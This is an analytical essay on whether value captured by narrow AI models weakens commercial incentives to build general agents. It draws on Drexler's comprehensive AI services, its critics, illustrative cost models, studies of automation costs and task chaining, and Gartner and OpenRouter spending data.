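# Does the Value Captured by Narrow AI Models Weaken the Commercial Pressure to Build General Agents?

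## What the services view predicted about the market for agents

Companies were making money from artificial intelligence well before they could buy a general-purpose system. Banks used models to flag suspicious card payments, and websites used them to pick which advertisement a visitor saw. Since about 2022, many of the same companies have also bought access to large language models, which can handle many unrelated jobs. The leading AI developers now sell systems that carry out assignments with little supervision.

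Many people who work on AI safety worry most about systems that act with little supervision, because a capable system that pursues open-ended goals is hard to correct. Some of them also saw hope in the economics. If specialised AI met most of what businesses need, there might not be much money in building something more general and autonomous, and firms might not bother. *Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), developed this argument most fully, although Drexler did not conclude that firms would not bother. The central question in the dispute that followed is how much more a firm would earn with a general agent than with the best alternative.

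### Narrow models, general-purpose models and general agents

Developers build or train a narrow model for one task or a small family of tasks. A payment company's fraud detector, for example, can only take in the details of a card transaction and return a score for how likely it is that the card was stolen.

A general-purpose model is a single model, usually a large language model, that people can use for many unrelated tasks. An insurer might use the same one to summarise claims, translate letters and draft replies to customers. People also call general-purpose models foundation models because developers build other products on them.

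A general agent is an AI system that carries out many kinds of multi-step tasks with little supervision. A manufacturer might ask one to find a cheaper supplier of cardboard boxes. The agent would search the market, write to suppliers, compare their quotes and draw up a contract. The same agent might then reconcile the manufacturer's accounts.

An AI system is an agent if it acts itself rather than leaving the action to a person, whether it is general or handles only a narrow range of tasks. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, quotes a passage in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to distinguish tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool because it scores several routes and shows the driver the best one. Karnofsky's agent would run the same calculation and then carry out the best action instead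 of displaying it.

Agency and generality exist in all four combinations. A trading algorithm that buys and sells shares within microseconds is an agent, but a narrow one. A chatbot that only answers questions, on subjects as varied as tax law, cooking and Python, is general but not much of an agent. People often treat the two properties as one, as RAND does when it models a "Tool World" against an "Agent World" whose agents are both autonomous and broadly capable. This makes evidence about demand easy to misread, because proof that firms want software to act without waiting for a human is not proof that they want one system for everything.

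### Drexler's case that agents add little

In 2019, most writing about very advanced AI described a single agent that rewrites its own code, becomes far more capable than people and pursues some goal in the world at large. Drexler called this the AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence". He described an alternative, comprehensive AI services, in which advanced AI is a growing set of systems that each focus on a task, such as translating, designing circuits or checking proofs. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

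The services are "comprehensive" only because one of them develops new services. When a customer has a task that no existing system handles, this service trains a new system or assembles one from existing parts. Together, the services can then do anything a general agent could do, although no single service can.

Drexler made the market prediction in Section 12 of the report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He began with two reasons people gave for thinking AGI agents unavoidable. The first was that self-improving AI would turn into such an agent whatever anyone intended. He answered that AI systems can automate research without being agents. The second was that agents would have such unique commercial (and military) value that nobody could resist building them.

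Drexler's answer to the commercial reason was that people value an AI system for what it does for them, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or designing a spacecraft. In practice, they care about the scope, quality and reliability of the service, and the time, money and human effort it takes to get it. No single service needs every competence that AI could have. A buyer with one job needs only the competences for that job, and a buyer whose needs keep changing can get new competences through the development service. Neither needs all the competences to be in one self-directed system. Drexler accepted that scientific curiosity and old ambitions would push people towards AGI agents, but argued that the stronger drives of military competition, economic competition and human welfare "do not in themselves call for such agents".

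He also thought services would be the better product. Engineers can test a component on its own, reuse it once it works, compare rival versions and use one system to look for faults in another. An AGI agent performs the same functions in one opaque system, and he thought building one would require conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services grow out of ordinary development work. He therefore expected the agent to arrive later, cost more and be harder to certify, while doing nothing the services could not. He concluded that the practical incentives for building one "appear surprisingly weak".

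This argument works well for a finished system of services but is weaker for the period before then, because it depends almost entirely on how quickly the development service can make new ones. No customer has an unmet need for long if a new service takes an afternoon to make. But if it takes a team of engineers half a year, many small and irregular jobs will never get their own service, and there will be a market for any system that can do those jobs without a new build.

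Drexler's target is also narrower than the title of section 12 suggests. He was arguing against a unitary, self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. His scheme counts agents with stable, bounded tasks as services, along with a service that coordinates all the others and gives the user one seamless interface to them. He wrote that the "C" in CAIS, his abbreviation for comprehensive AI services, is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. A product that accepts any office assignment and internally divides it among specialised components would therefore fit his services model, even though customers would be buying what is, to them, a general agent. Strong sales of such products would not contradict his claim about architecture, but they would undermine the hope that specialised products leave little demand for general, autonomous ones.

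### Little value is not the same as nobody building it

At the end of section 12, Drexler wrote that, because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI, someone will probably build it "unless actively prevented". People sometimes misremember the services view as a prediction that AGI agents will not happen. Drexler expected agents to arrive after the services and to add relatively little. This was reassuring because a world that already had powerful services would be better able to manage a dangerous agent.

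He also expected agents because developers with services good enough to build any AI system could use them to build an AGI agent more easily. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, raised this point in the comments under Shah's summary. He asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them, and connect both to the internet. Shah replied that Drexler probably would not call the result an AGI agent, since nobody had trained the whole assembly towards a single long-term goal. Shah may well be right about Drexler's definition, but that does not make the assembly any harder to build or sell.

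So good services reduce both the value an agent adds and its cost. Whether building an agent becomes more or less profitable depends on which falls faster, and section 12 estimates neither.

### What Drexler changed in 2023

The report came out in January 2019. A month later OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, and the technology then developed in a way Drexler had not anticipated. He revisited his predictions in 2023.

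He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology supplied many different services, and developers got specialised versions by adapting a general model with further training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or a well-chosen prompt. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He still saw good commercial reasons for adapting a general model to specific tasks, because the adapted versions perform better, cost less and behave more reliably.

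He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents are more valuable than equally capable arrangements of task-focused ones, and he attributed the continuing interest in them to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights. But he had become less sure that they would be hard to build. Language models had shown how a single system can have broad abilities, which he thought undercut his complexity argument significantly, though not decisively, and general agents now looked more directly accessible than he had supposed. Overall, he judged that services had reduced the value of AGI agents and that developers would probably build them anyway. He also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models and gradually become the functional equivalents of general agents, with better means of monitoring and control.

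The revision affects funding more than Drexler made explicit. In 2019, ryan_b, commenting on Shah's summary, pointed out a nice side effect of the services approach, which is that every research dollar and every PhD that goes into a bounded service does not go into an unbounded agent. This effect is much weaker when services and agents start from the same general-purpose model rather than separate projects, because the money that pays for the insurer's claims assistant also helps to pay for the model the agent is built on.

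### Why the critics expected buyers

Gwern's essay was already in circulation in 2019, and a commenter on Shah's summary brought it up. Gwern argued against trying to keep AI safe by limiting it to tools. His economic argument is about the human who has to read the tool's output and act on it.

It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a share *h* of the total time, then even making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human overseer takes up half of the time behind each decision will never trade more than twice as fast, however good its algorithm becomes. The better the AI, the more the firm gains by removing the person, even if it has to accept a system that is worse in other respects.

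Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that the programs suggested. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human contribution shrank to preparing openings. He granted that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but he expected the pressure to persist.

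The argument is convincing about autonomy but offers little support for generality. High-frequency trading, chess programs and YouTube's recommender (which Gwern cites because Google moved it from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning) are all narrow, and all fit within Drexler's scheme.

Gwern also claimed that agents learn better, because an AI that can act can choose which data to study, how long to compute, which experiments to run and which outside software to consult. He offered a short proof that, with enough data, an agent should at least match a tool and often beat it, since it can always decline to act and do whatever the tool would have done. This is hard to fault as a claim about performance, but customers also look at price, and a slightly better agent will not win many contracts at five times the cost. Gwern did say that agents can get better results with less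 computation and data, but his proof does not establish that.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) supplied the step from autonomy to generality in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He summarised the services view as holding that there will not be "very much demand for unified AIs", since systems of services will do large tasks just as well or better. He then considered a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's implementation of it. The company has no reason to keep her, but something must take over her role of connecting the services to each other. A system that can combine many services to perform new tasks needs a broad understanding of the world. Ngo therefore expected narrow AIs to consolidate into one overall system, quite possibly with a goal as unbounded as maximising shareholder value.

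In *Drexler on AI Risk*, Peter McCluskey (2019) considered how much Drexler's approach would slow a project to cure cancer. People would break the project into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each goal was acceptable. In passages that Robin Hanson quoted, McCluskey guessed that the checking might delay a cure by hours or perhaps by months. He could not think of a realistic case in which he expected the delay to create a strong incentive to use an agent, but he found the cancer case close enough to be unsettling. That seems a fair statement of what was known. A company could tolerate a delay of hours, but a delay of months would give it a reason to switch to an agent if it had competitors.

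### Do tasks come apart?

Ngo also doubted that services could compete with general agents, because many complex tasks do not divide easily into separate parts. To write his review, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another service that wrote the essay. Even when tasks can be divided, people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of them. If services turn out to need the same faculties too, it is cheaper to build those faculties once. A system that learns new tasks as quickly as a person does also saves its owner the work of retraining.

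Ngo still broadly agreed with Drexler that services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. Shah also expected services to come first, but he thought a unified agent would then outperform them at most tasks, because in recent machine learning, systems that learned a whole task from end to end had repeatedly beaten systems that engineers had assembled from hand-designed parts. Drexler replied in an email, part of which Shah posted, that people share an intuition that AGI agents would be more integrated, flexible or efficient, and that he believed this intuition was wrong. He attributed it to an illusion of simplicity, in which anything looks simple when its mechanism is hidden.

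In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) treated the dispute between Drexler and his critics as one about "lumpiness", or how many tasks it pays to put into one system. Economists have long asked the same question about companies, which they call "make versus buy". A firm does better to make a thing itself when the thing needs tight coordination with the firm's core decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract for it. Otherwise it does better to buy, and smaller units tend to be more efficient. Hanson mostly sided with Drexler. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies, but most scholars no longer think unregulated firms would grow that large, and Hanson thought people in AI safety were repeating the mistake with software.

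Language tasks have turned out to share enough faculties that a single model can serve thousands of them, as Drexler's 2023 revision more or less concedes. Ngo and Shah were right about that shared base. It is still unclear what buyers want on top of it, and Hanson's test is a sensible way to think about the question. Matching invoices to orders has a clear input and a clear output, so a company can leave it to a specialised system. Negotiating an acquisition involves law, finance and personalities that all affect each other from one day to the next. A general agent should command a premium for work like this, where people can recognise a good result but can't specify it in advance, if the agent can do the work at all.

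### Who gets there first

The early remark closest to the question of captured value is Shah's reply to John Maxwell, a commenter on his summary. Maxwell had suggested that even if researchers discovered "one true learning algorithm", developers could use it in each service without making the services any more agent-like. Shah mostly agreed, but predicted that someone in that world would still build an AGI agent, because it could bring lots of economic benefits that had "not already been captured" by services.

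Shah was describing a world in which the breakthrough comes before the services have spread. The same sentence supports the hopeful argument if services spread first and capture most of the benefits, because whoever builds the agent afterwards then has little left to gain.

Nobody in the thread could say how much of the market services would leave for agents. Donald Hobson argued that limited AI of the kind Drexler described could automate a good deal of the economy and still leave large incentives to make AGI. Shah called this the crux for many people and said he was quite unsure about it. He found it plausible that services could do most things, leaving no very large incentive to make AGI, especially if the "factored cognition" hypothesis is true. According to that hypothesis, people can break hard reasoning into small pieces that separate workers or AI systems solve without seeing the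 whole.

Later writers have mostly asserted the incentive without measuring it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories make their AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The research group AI Impacts opened a wiki page titled *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, and its one-sentence answer in July 2024 was that such systems appear likely to often be commercially desirable relative to tools. That answer gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. Every argument so far is equally consistent with a general agent being worth two per cent more than the services it replaces or ten times as much.

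### Commercial pressure as a difference between two profits

To get at the size, it helps to define commercial pressure as a subtraction. It is the profit a firm expects if it builds or uses a general agent, minus the profit it expects from its best alternative:

pressure = profit with the agent − profit with the best alternative

Suppose a bank earns $50 million a year from a narrow fraud-detection model. A developer offers it a general agent for $5 million that would save $30 million a year on loan paperwork. If the bank's only alternative is to keep its clerks, it compares $75 million with the agent to $50 million without it, so the pressure is $25 million. If somebody also sells a narrow model for checking loan documents that would save the bank $20 million after its own costs, the best alternative rises to $70 million and the pressure drops to $5 million. The most the developer could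 charge for the agent also drops, from $30 million to $10 million, so the developer has less reason to build it.

The fraud detector does not affect the bank's incentive to buy the agent, because the bank keeps that $50 million either way. The same would be true if fraud detection earned ten times as much. However profitable a narrow model is, it weakens the commercial case for general agents only if it does work that an agent would otherwise have done, at a cost that leaves less value for the agent to add.

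There are several channels through which narrow models could change the difference, and they need not all push the same way:

1. Buyers' remaining needs. Each task that a narrow model handles well is one that the agent can no longer claim as its own gain, but some tasks are too rare or too varied to repay a model of their own.
2. Prices. A cheap specialised model gives customers somewhere else to go, which limits what the seller of a general one can charge.
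3. The choices of firms that already earn money from narrow AI. They may hold back from a product that would displace their own profits, or they may spend those profits on building it.
4. Investors' expectations. People who fund a developer for what agents might earn in ten years' time may care very little about what narrow models earn today.
5. The developers' own use. A laboratory that wants agents for its own research has a reason to build them even if no customer ever asks.
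6. The cost of restraint. The more a firm or a country can get from narrow models, the less it gives up by leaving general agents alone.

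## Which tasks narrow models can pay for, and what they leave over

A company will pay for a narrow model only if the task is worth more to it than the model costs. Most of the cost comes before the model does any useful work, when engineers collect examples, train the model and connect it to the company's other software. They then have to keep it working as conditions change. A bank that handles millions of card payments a month can spread these costs over so many payments that each one's share is tiny. The same bank might value an antique violin as loan collateral only twice a year, so it will keep calling an expert for that.

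Developers therefore build narrow models for the big, repetitive tasks first. How much this weakens the commercial case for a general agent depends on how much the remaining tasks are worth.

### A simple model of the leftovers

A task's yearly value is what the company would gain in a year if a machine did the task perfectly and for free. A narrow model for the task has a yearly set-up cost, F, which is the price of building the model spread over its working life, plus a year's maintenance. For simplicity, F is the same for every task. The company builds a narrow model for each task worth at least F and gains the task's value minus F. It builds no model for tasks worth less than F, and their combined value is the residual value.

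A general agent that could do every task would then add:

gain from the agent = value of all tasks − (value of the tasks with narrow models − their set-up costs)

The part in brackets is the surplus the company already earns from narrow models.

Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks, ranked from most to least valuable, and the i-th task is worth $10 million divided by i each year. The first is worth $10 million, the second $5 million and the last $1,000, for a total of $97.9 million a year. If the company has no narrow models and a general agent costs nothing to set up or run, the agent adds the full $97.9 million.

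Now let F be $200,000. The fiftieth task is worth exactly that, so the company builds 50 narrow models. Those 50 tasks are 0.5% of the list but account for 46% of the value, or $45.0 million. The models cost $10 million, leaving a surplus of $35.0 million. The agent now adds $62.9 million, made up of $52.9 million in residual value from the other 9,950 tasks and the $10 million the company saves by no longer needing the narrow models.

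If F is $20,000, the company builds 500 narrow models, again for a total of $10 million. They serve tasks worth $67.9 million, and the agent adds $39.9 million.

Narrow models have therefore cut the pressure by 36% in one case and 59% in the other. Those are large reductions, but the agent is still worth tens of millions of dollars a year to this company. If F fell by another factor of ten, to $2,000, the agent would still be worth about $17 million.

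Timing also matters a little, because once the company has paid to build its narrow models, it can't recover that money by switching to an agent. It would save only the maintenance, so with F at $200,000 the agent would add between $52.9 million and $62.9 million.

How the value is distributed across tasks matters much more. If the same $97.9 million were spread evenly, each task would be worth about $9,800, no narrow model would pay for itself at either value of F, and the pressure would not fall. If a single task held nearly all the value, one narrow model would remove nearly all the pressure. The example is therefore only as reliable as the evidence on set-up costs and the distribution of value.

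### What narrow models have cost to set up

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an MIT-led study, is the best-known attempt to measure both. It covers computer vision, software that recognises things in images. The team searched O*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into tasks, and found 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for damage. They surveyed people familiar with each job about how accurate a worker has to be. Then they estimated what a system that accurate would cost over five years and compared that with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

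Engineering was a large part of the cost. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that a system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, that is about $596,000 a year without discounting, before any spending on data or computing. They took these figures from a single earlier case study and applied them to every task. This is a weakness, but doubling the engineering costs or cutting them by 80% did not change the overall findings.

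The paper gives the example of a small bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled. A camera system that did this perfectly would save the bakery about $14,000 a year in wages, which would not cover the system's maintenance.

Most tasks were more like the bakery's than like card fraud. Only 23% of the wages that US businesses pay for vision tasks went to tasks that a firm would save money by automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The researchers also tried a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team costing $165,000 up front and $122,840 a year. That comes to about $156,000 a year, a little less than the higher value of F in the example above. In this case, the share of wages going to tasks worth automating rose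 only to 49%.

They also found that system costs had to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise linearly. The illustrative company follows the same pattern. Cutting F from $200,000 to $20,000 makes another $23 million of tasks worth automating, and cutting it to $2,000 adds about $23 million more. The example's relationship between cost and automation is therefore at least reasonable for vision work.

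These results are dated because they use US wages from 2022, cloud prices from 2023 and an image model of a size that was common in the 2010s. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, models a firm that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. For a firm building its own systems, it would be worthwhile to automate work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for vision work. Only 2.4% would be fully automated, meaning that the system takes over all of the visual part of a task.

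Partial automation is common in their results because high accuracy is so expensive. For a simple two-way classification, such as whether a part is defective, they estimated that a small training effort could replace 80% of the labour. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size raised this only to 91%. The example of the illustrative company was therefore too optimistic about narrow models, because it counted the full value of each model's task as captured. If people still do a fifth of the work on a task with a narrow model, an agent could also compete for that fifth.

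The two studies model costs differently, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. Li and colleagues also used a survey from late 2023 and took their engineering, data and computing costs from the earlier paper, so the later figure isn't a new measurement of set-up costs.

In both studies, automation is worthwhile for much more of the work when firms share a system. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 88% of pay for vision tasks would be worth automating if a single system did a given task for the entire US economy. In the 2026 study, the figure is 96.7% when firms in the same detailed industry group share a system, and 99.6% when the whole economy does. No bakery can afford its own ingredient checker, but a supplier that sells one to thousands of bakeries might make a good profit.

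The earlier paper gives good reasons why sharing would be slow. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, signing up many small customers is expensive, and firms may not want to hand over their data. The paper describes a manufacturer of industrial parts that wanted to use customers' photographs of broken parts to identify which replacements to ship. The parts were the firm's own designs, and no outside supplier would have had the pictures.

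So a large share of the value that narrow models leave over is probably in tasks peculiar to one firm, rather than in small tasks. Using an agent for these tasks would also take some work, because somebody would have to give it the manufacturer's catalogue and check that it could tell one bracket from another.

### An agent with costs of its own

The assumption that the agent is free was generous. The table shows how much the agent would add to the same illustrative company, in millions of dollars a year, under different cost assumptions.

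| The agent's costs | No narrow models | F = $200,000 | F = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 62.9 | 39.9 |
| A fixed $50m a year | 47.9 | 12.9 | −10.1 |
| $5,000 a year for each task it does | 71.8 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Errors that lose a fifth of each task's value | 78.3 | 47.2 | 28.7 |

In every row, narrow models matter more in percentage terms once the agent has costs. The hopeful argument is strongest when the cost is fixed. An agent that costs $50 million a year is a very good investment for a company with no narrow models but a bad one for a company that can build them for $20,000 each, so narrow models stop the project. But this holds only if one customer has to pay the whole cost. A developer that can sell the same agent to fifty such companies needs to recover only $1 million a year from each, so the project goes ahead in all three columns.

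The cost per task is harder to reduce by selling to more customers, because someone has to explain each job to the agent, give it access to the right files and check the results. At $5,000 a task, the bottom 8,000 tasks are no longer worth giving to the agent, and narrow models reduce the pressure by 49% or 81%. This cost makes the agent unprofitable on tasks too small for a narrow model, where it had its main advantage.

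With F at $200,000, the company keeps narrow models for about ten of its most valuable tasks, where losing a fifth of the value to the agent's errors would cost more than a narrow model. It gives everything else to the agent.

Some evidence suggests that the price of running a general model is not what holds businesses back. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) examined how businesses use Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, when they pay by the amount of text it processes. Tasks typical of computer and mathematical jobs cost over 50% more than sales tasks but dominated usage, and more expensive tasks were generally used more. The report concluded that customers care more about what the model does well and how much value it creates than about price.

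That seems right for the tasks in the data. But the data cover only tasks that businesses had already decided to give to Claude, so we can't tell from them how many small tasks businesses left out because setting them up and checking them was too much trouble. For the long tail of small tasks, people's time probably costs more than the model, and cheaper general models would not do much to reduce the time needed.

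### When tasks are linked

So far we have treated the value of the company's work as the sum of the values of its separate tasks. But the output of one task is usually the input to another, and this can create value that pricing each task alone would miss.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, worked out one way this happens. In their model a job is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or hand it to AI and check the result, repeating the attempt until it succeeds. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the final output. The expected cost of such a chain is:

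cost of chain = time to prompt and check the last step ÷ probability that every step succeeds

Their worked example has three steps, which take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand. With AI, a person spends 25, 3.5 and 4 units prompting and checking one attempt at each step, and the attempts succeed 95%, 30% and 90% of the time.

If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two and AI should do the last. The first step costs 25 with a person and 25 ÷ 0.95 = 26.3 with AI. The middle step costs 6 with a person and 3.5 ÷ 0.3 = 11.7 with AI. The last step is cheaper with AI, at 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4. The total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4.

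If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the end result, the cost is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. This is the cheapest arrangement even though AI fails one of the steps 70% of the time, because having a person do that step would mean paying for the expensive first step separately. Joining the steps saves almost 20 units, which looking at each step on its own would not reveal.

This raises the pressure to build agents if only an agent can join the tasks. Suppose joining them is worth another $30 million a year to the illustrative company. A free agent would then add $127.9 million without narrow models, and $92.9 million or $69.9 million with them. Narrow models would reduce the pressure by 27% or 45%, compared with 36% or 59% without the extra $30 million.

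The chain result depends on checking being easy. Demirer and colleagues assume that a report takes no longer to check when AI has also found the data and run the analysis behind it. They note that the result still holds if each added step makes checking take longer, as long as the extra time is less than the step would take on its own. But in law or accounting, the extra time could easily be more than that.

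They also compared their predictions with data on which work tasks people use Claude for. AI-performed steps came in consecutive runs far more often than expected by chance, and similar steps were more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. This is evidence that links between tasks affect how people use AI, though it doesn't measure the links' dollar value.

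Narrow models can also increase the pressure. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb studied work in which the qualities of different tasks multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the rest. They found that automation in such work "scales the value of remaining bottleneck tasks". Suppose a product earns $100 million times the quality of its design times the quality of its testing. If both are at 50%, it earns $25 million, and an agent that perfects the testing adds another $25 million. If a narrow model has already perfected the design, the same agent adds $50 million.

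This can happen only when the agent cannot do the narrow model's job itself. An agent that could do both tasks perfectly would add $75 million to a company without the narrow model but only $50 million to a company with it. So narrow models that earn a surplus always reduce the gain from a truly general agent. But a good narrow model may be a reason to get one of the less capable agents that companies can buy now.

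*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reaches a related result for clusters of tasks in which doing one task makes a worker better at the others. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster adds little or no value, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to maintain their skills. Automating the rest adds more. Narrow models that can do only part of a cluster would then capture less value than the number of tasks they cover suggests.

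But an agent that can do only part of the work has the same problem. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks whose failure holds back everything else. An agent that does nine-tenths of a job but fails at the last tenth may therefore capture much less than nine-tenths of the value.

A company may not need a general agent to link its tasks, either. A supplier can build a product around a whole workflow, such as handling an insurance claim from the first phone call to the payment. The whole workflow may be worth more than the product costs, even if no single step is worth its own model. *The Orchestration Gap* (2026) argues that automation stalls in complex industries because nothing coordinates the steps, not because AI lacks the ability to do them. It proposes a coordinating layer that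 routes work, tracks its progress and stops for human approval at set points. The argument is plausible, but its curve showing value rising with autonomy is a sketch that isn't based on measurements.

Insurers carry out the steps of millions of claims in much the same order, so a product built for claims can capture most of the value of connecting those steps. The need to connect tasks favours general agents mainly when the order of the tasks keeps changing, as it does when companies negotiate an acquisition.

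### New tasks and cheaper set-up

Both MIT studies assume a fixed list of tasks, but companies keep acquiring new ones, and each new narrow model takes time to build. If a tenth of the illustrative company's narrow-model surplus is always missing because some models aren't ready yet, the gain from a free agent rises from $62.9 million to $66.4 million, or from $39.9 million to $45.7 million.

Short-lived tasks are a bigger problem for narrow models, because the company has less time to earn back the cost of building them. With the engineering costs that Svanberg and colleagues used, a system costs about $1.1 million a year if it lasts two years, compared with $596,000 a year if it lasts five.

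Cheaper fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples of the task) has the opposite effect. It lowers F, so more tasks get their own models and the agent has less to add. Historically, machines have gained on people fairly slowly. In the preliminary draft *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that capital's productivity at individual tasks in the US has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's.

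The cost of AI systems could fall much faster than that. Svanberg and colleagues simulated yearly declines of 10% to 50%. If costs halved every year, half of vision tasks would be worth automating within individual firms by 2026. If they fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. These scenarios start from 2022 costs, and nobody seems to have checked them against what firms now pay to set up a system.

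In the extreme case, Drexler's service that develops other services, set-up costs are close to zero. If F fell to $1,000 in the illustrative company, each of the 10,000 tasks would have its own model, and a general agent that cost nothing would add only $10 million, about a tenth of what it added at the start.

F falls mostly when developers can start from a better general-purpose model. In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues thought such models were unlikely to fully replace specialised ones in vision, because firms keep much of the relevant data private and progress might slow. They expected language skills to carry over between tasks much more easily than vision skills. For many office tasks, a "narrow model" may now be a general-purpose model with some instructions and a folder of company documents, so spending on it also helps fund agents.

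## How spending has split between specialised and general models

If specialised models already met most business needs, customers would have little reason to keep spending more on general-purpose ones. The research firm Gartner (2026) publishes figures that offer a rough check. In July 2026 it put worldwide customer spending on AI models and platforms at these amounts, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Increase |
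|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose generative models | 11.4 | 23.4 | 11.9 |
| Specialised generative models | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Platforms for data science and machine learning | 19.4 | 26.4 | 7.0 |
| Platforms for developing AI applications | 6.9 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Gartner (2025) counts a generative model as specialised if its developer trained or fine-tuned it on data from one industry or business process, such as insurance claims. Spending on specialised models is growing about twice as fast as spending on general ones, and their share of combined spending rises from 12% to 17%. But nearly four-fifths of the added spending still goes to general models, because specialised models start from a small base.

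The dollar amounts matter more than the shares, because developers decide whether to build a model based on what they expect to earn from it. If both growth rates somehow lasted, specialised spending would overtake general spending in 2030. By then customers would be spending about $400 billion a year on general models, so these models could lose half the market and still be far more worth building than they are today.

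### How far to trust the figures

The 2026 column is a forecast, and Gartner's previous forecast was inaccurate. In July 2025, it expected customers to spend $13.1 billion on general models and $1.1 billion on specialised ones that year. A year later, it estimated 2025 spending at $11.4 billion and $1.6 billion respectively. Unless Gartner also changed what it counts, general models sold worse than it expected and specialised ones sold better.

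However, Gartner's forecast for general models now looks too low. It is meant to cover the whole market, yet it is not far above what Anthropic alone booked in half a year. Either Gartner counts much less than developers count as revenue, perhaps by leaving out subscriptions to finished products, or spending has grown faster than it predicted. If most of the spending missing from the forecast is on general models, which seems likely, the specialised share is well below 17%.

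Data-science and machine-learning platforms are the closest category in the table to older narrow models such as fraud detectors. But this row covers what companies pay for the tools to build and run models, which can be far less than the models are worth to them. A bank whose fraud detector is worth $50 million a year might pay a few hundred thousand dollars for the software behind it, or nothing if its engineers use free tools. So the $26.4 billion for these platforms and the $23.4 billion for general models don't show that narrow AI is still slightly ahead.

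The table may also understate the effect of specialised models. If a specialised model does a job for a tenth of the price of a general model, each dollar spent on it could replace up to ten dollars of spending on the general model. At that ratio, $4.9 billion of specialised spending would buy work that costs $49 billion at general-model prices. Customers would probably have bought much less work at the higher price, but the displaced spending could still be well above $4.9 billion.

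### Counting uses instead of dollars

In April, Gartner (2025) also predicted that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose language models. Gartner was predicting the volume of use, not its value, so the forecast does not imply that specialised models will win most of the market.

A company that sends three requests to specialised models for every one it sends to a general model would meet Gartner's prediction. If the general model costs ten times as much per request, the company would still spend 77% of its model budget on it. Counting requests also gives the most weight to big, repetitive tasks, where a narrow model was already worth paying for. A fraud detector that checks a million payments counts as a million uses, however little an extra check is worth.

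Gartner also predicts that in 2027 more than half of the generative models in companies will be specific to an industry or function. This prediction has a similar problem, because it counts every model equally. In a company with 50 specialised models and one general agent, 98% of the models would be specialised, even if the agent did most of the valuable work.

Gartner also defines specialisation broadly. In the April announcement, it included language models that companies customise with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant company documents and adds them to the model's instructions. A company that did this with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic would still be paying a general-model developer for every request.

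### What developers choose when they can pick any model

OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The team came from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Neither is neutral, because OpenRouter benefits when customers use many different models and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies.

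The researchers sorted models by size and by whether they were open-weight, but not by specialisation. Anyone may download, run and further train an open-weight model. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025, but most of the leading ones are general-purpose, so this share does not measure the use of specialised models. More than half of the tokens that open-weight models handled were for roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters.

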